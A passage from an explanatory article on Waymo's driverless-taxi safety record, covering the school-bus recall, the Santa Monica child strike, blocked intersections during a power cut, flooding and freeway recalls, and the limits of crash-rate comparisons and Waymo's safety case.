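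Taking the cars off freeways also moves trips onto surface streets, where human drivers have roughly two to three times as many injury crashes per mile. The suspension protects road workers from this fault, but nobody outside Waymo can tell whether it makes passengers safer, because the company's own freeway crash rate is unknown.

### The Atlanta school bus

On 22 September 2025, a school bus in Atlanta stopped to let children off. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended its stop arm and the bar that keeps children from walking close to the front bumper. A driverless Waymo came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. Then it drove around the front of the bus, near the children getting off, and continued down the road along the bus's left side.

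NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. In its summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

Waymo filed a recall on 10 December covering 3,067 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), it explained that the software was already designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses, when a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted what other road users would do. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus could drive on because its software calculated that it was in the bus's way.

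Waymo installed that release widely in mid-September. The company dates the first known case of the fault to 22 September, the day of the Atlanta incident, but the two may be different events. Waymo describes a car that slowed to 5 mph and then proceeded, while NHTSA describes one that stopped first. Waymo also says it found its case through its own monitoring.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, issued between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

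The violations continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo passed another school bus in Austin, where the school district had already reported many violations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety changes, has published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

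In this case the software did stop the taxi, which was the first of the passing vehicles to stop. The software then queried a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the taxi drove past while the stop arms were still out. So the failure was partly human, and a software update for the original fault would not necessarily have prevented it. It was still a failure of Waymo's service, because remote assistants are part of that service.

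Five human drivers passed the same bus, four while the Waymo was waiting and one following it. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers break this law before deciding on the December recall. Waymo did not give that rate in the recall report, so outsiders can't tell whether its cars broke the law more often than people do.

The Austin district disagreed. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, it described a Waymo that drove past a stopped bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student* reported that the violations continued despite several attempts to correct them.

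Illegal passes like these don't raise the crash rate until someone gets hurt. Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week, or roughly 18 million miles between mid-September and mid-November 2025. At their usual rate, they would have had about 12 injury crashes over that distance. If one in every 1,000 illegal passes hit a child, the 12 passes that led to citations would add 0.012 expected crashes, an increase of 0.1%. Even if the true number of passes were 50 times as high, the increase would be only 5%, too small to notice in two months of data, although each pass exposes children to a danger the law exists to prevent.

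### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, during morning drop-off, a driverless Waymo hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child, who was nine according to Teoh and colleagues, ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries.

This was an injury crash in the Los Angeles area, so it should already be among the seven pedestrian crashes in Waymo's count. But the count can't show whether a careful driver would have avoided the crash.

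Waymo said its taxi braked from 17 mph to under 6 before hitting the child, and estimated that a human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph, according to Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026). Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* adds that the estimate came from a peer-reviewed model of a fully attentive driver.

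That difference matters to the child because an impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. But the estimate covers only how quickly a driver reacts once the child appears. A cautious driver who saw children, a crossing guard and a line of double-parked cars might already have been going more slowly. A rough calculation, which treats the child as standing still, suggests that even a slightly slower approach could have mattered, since a car that braked equally hard over the same distance would have stopped short of the child if it had started at just under 16 mph.

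NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says the agency will examine whether the car showed appropriate caution and obeyed the speed limit. The NTSB is also investigating. An average injury rate can't show whether the cars are cautious enough near schools, because seven pedestrian crashes in 271 million miles would be an excellent record even if the cars drove a little too fast there.

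NHTSA will also look at what the car did after the impact. In Santa Monica, Waymo called 911, and the car moved to the side of the road and waited. A more worrying incident happened in Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, when a Waymo stopped and stayed on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. A human driver would probably have moved the car at the first shout. Both incidents count equally in a crash rate if someone is hurt, whatever the car does next.

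### Blocked streets

Neither Waymo's first six recalls nor NHTSA's school-bus and Santa Monica investigations concern a taxi blocking an emergency vehicle in Atlanta. This is only weak evidence that no taxi has done so, because NHTSA's crash reporting does not cover delays.

During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, groups of Waymo taxis stood still at intersections where the traffic lights had gone out. Thubron reported that the cars were treating the dark signals as four-way stops, which is the standard rule. A line of stopped taxis can delay a fire engine without causing a crash. If someone dies because help came late, the death will not appear in any comparison of crash rates.

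The crash rates also leave out dangers like the November freeway incident, in which a Waymo car responded badly to highway patrol officers slowing traffic on an ordinary stretch of road. Waymo's June recall software was supposed to improve how its cars respond to emergency vehicles in possible construction zones, which is a slightly different situation.

### New software, cars, cities and weather

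The freeway recall was Waymo's sixth, and two more followed on 30 November 2026. The table shows the four recalls filed between May 2025 and June 2026. The first figure comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), and the flooding figure comes from its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

| Recall | Vehicles | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Low-speed collisions with gates and chains |
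| December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving past stopped school buses |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded roads |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Driving into freeway construction zones |

Recalls are not a good measure of how dangerous a fleet is. A company that looks hard for faults and reports them may issue more recalls than one that does not. Waymo can also update all its cars within days, while ordinary recalls depend on owners visiting a dealer. But the school-bus recall shows that a good record can mislead. Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles when a routine change to how they make predictions caused them to behave dangerously around school buses.

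Waymo's cars now drive about 3.9 million miles a week and would normally have about 10 injury crashes in four weeks. If a software release doubled that rate, Waymo could expect to notice within a month or so, well before outsiders could. But a release that doubled the rate of serious-injury crashes would add only roughly one every six months, based on the rate through June, and nobody could distinguish that increase from chance.

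The same difficulty applies to new vehicles. In July 2026 an SUV hit a Waymo from behind in Las Vegas, struck a utility pole and rolled back into the taxi, seriously injuring the SUV's driver. The taxi was a Zeekr RT, not one of the Jaguars that Waymo uses in Atlanta, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash*. Nothing in the account suggests that the new model was to blame. Las Vegas is outside the five-area comparison, so Waymo's figures will not include this crash unless the company adds the city.

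Waymo's record is fairly encouraging for ordinary streets in a new city. Its injury crash rate varies much less across the five areas than the human rate does, and the two newest areas, Austin and Atlanta, fit the pattern. A sixth American city with similar streets and weather would probably fit too. Teoh and colleagues warn, however, that their results may not apply to future locations.

Waymo's cars handle bad weather less well. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected the water, slowed down and kept going. Waymo then further restricted where and in what conditions its cars could drive when fast roads might flood, but it was still working on a permanent fix when it filed a recall. The recall covers both its fifth- and sixth-generation systems, so newer hardware did not solve the problem.

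Hawkins reported that Waymo paused its service in Atlanta and San Antonio in May because of flooded roads. Stopping was the safe choice, but the human benchmark still includes crashes by people who drove through the storm. If Waymo published the hours of each suspension, researchers could remove crashes in those hours from the human data and see how much the comparison changes.

Waymo says the cities in its comparison get no appreciable snowfall, so neither its crash rates nor the human ones cover driving in snow. The company now carries passengers in Denver, where winter driving will test its cars. The 82% and 95% figures can't show how the cars will do on ice, where a car may detect a hazard in time and still be unable to stop.

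### The safety case

Waymo uses a safety case, not its crash record, to decide whether a new version is ready. A safety case is a formal argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate on public roads without a human driver. Waymo's aim is the "absence of unreasonable risk".

The process begins with the hazards the cars might face. Waymo groups these by whether they involve the vehicle itself, its driving behavior or the way the company runs the service, and sets criteria that a new version must meet. It tests each combination of software and hardware against those criteria before release. There is also a separate analysis of whether the process itself is appropriate.

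The crash record shows how often the cars crashed in places where they have already driven. A safety case has to cover a closed freeway lane or a snowy street before the first passenger rides through it, and it can count passing a school bus as a failure even if no child is near. But a safety case can't be proved right in advance, because the people who write it may overlook a hazard or test for it badly.

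Waymo argues that each good result on the road adds confidence in its approval process, and therefore in the process's results in new places. This is partly right, because a process that had repeatedly approved bad drivers could not have produced such low injury rates in five areas. But the same process approved the August 2025 release that led cars to pass school buses, and later a construction-zone fix that failed within months. Its record is strong on common crashes but much weaker on unusual situations where the cars must obey a signal or a person.

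Outsiders can also check the crash record much more easily than Waymo's process for approving releases, because the Safety Impact Hub does not list the acceptance criteria for a release or the test results behind it. Readers can see that the process exists but cannot judge how demanding it is.

Waymo cites a different RAND study to explain why it does not wait until the technology is perfect. In that study's model, introducing driverless cars when they were only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it does not justify releasing a version with a known fault near schools or road workers, since a company can keep the cars running elsewhere while it repairs the fault.

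California has taken roughly that approach. Waymo may still carry passengers on the state's surface streets, but it may not run driverless cars on freeways until it shows that its corrective action works. That will require evidence about how the cars handle construction zones, which more safe miles in San Francisco or Atlanta would not provide. The November incidents give regulators good reason to examine Waymo's tests before the cars return to freeways.
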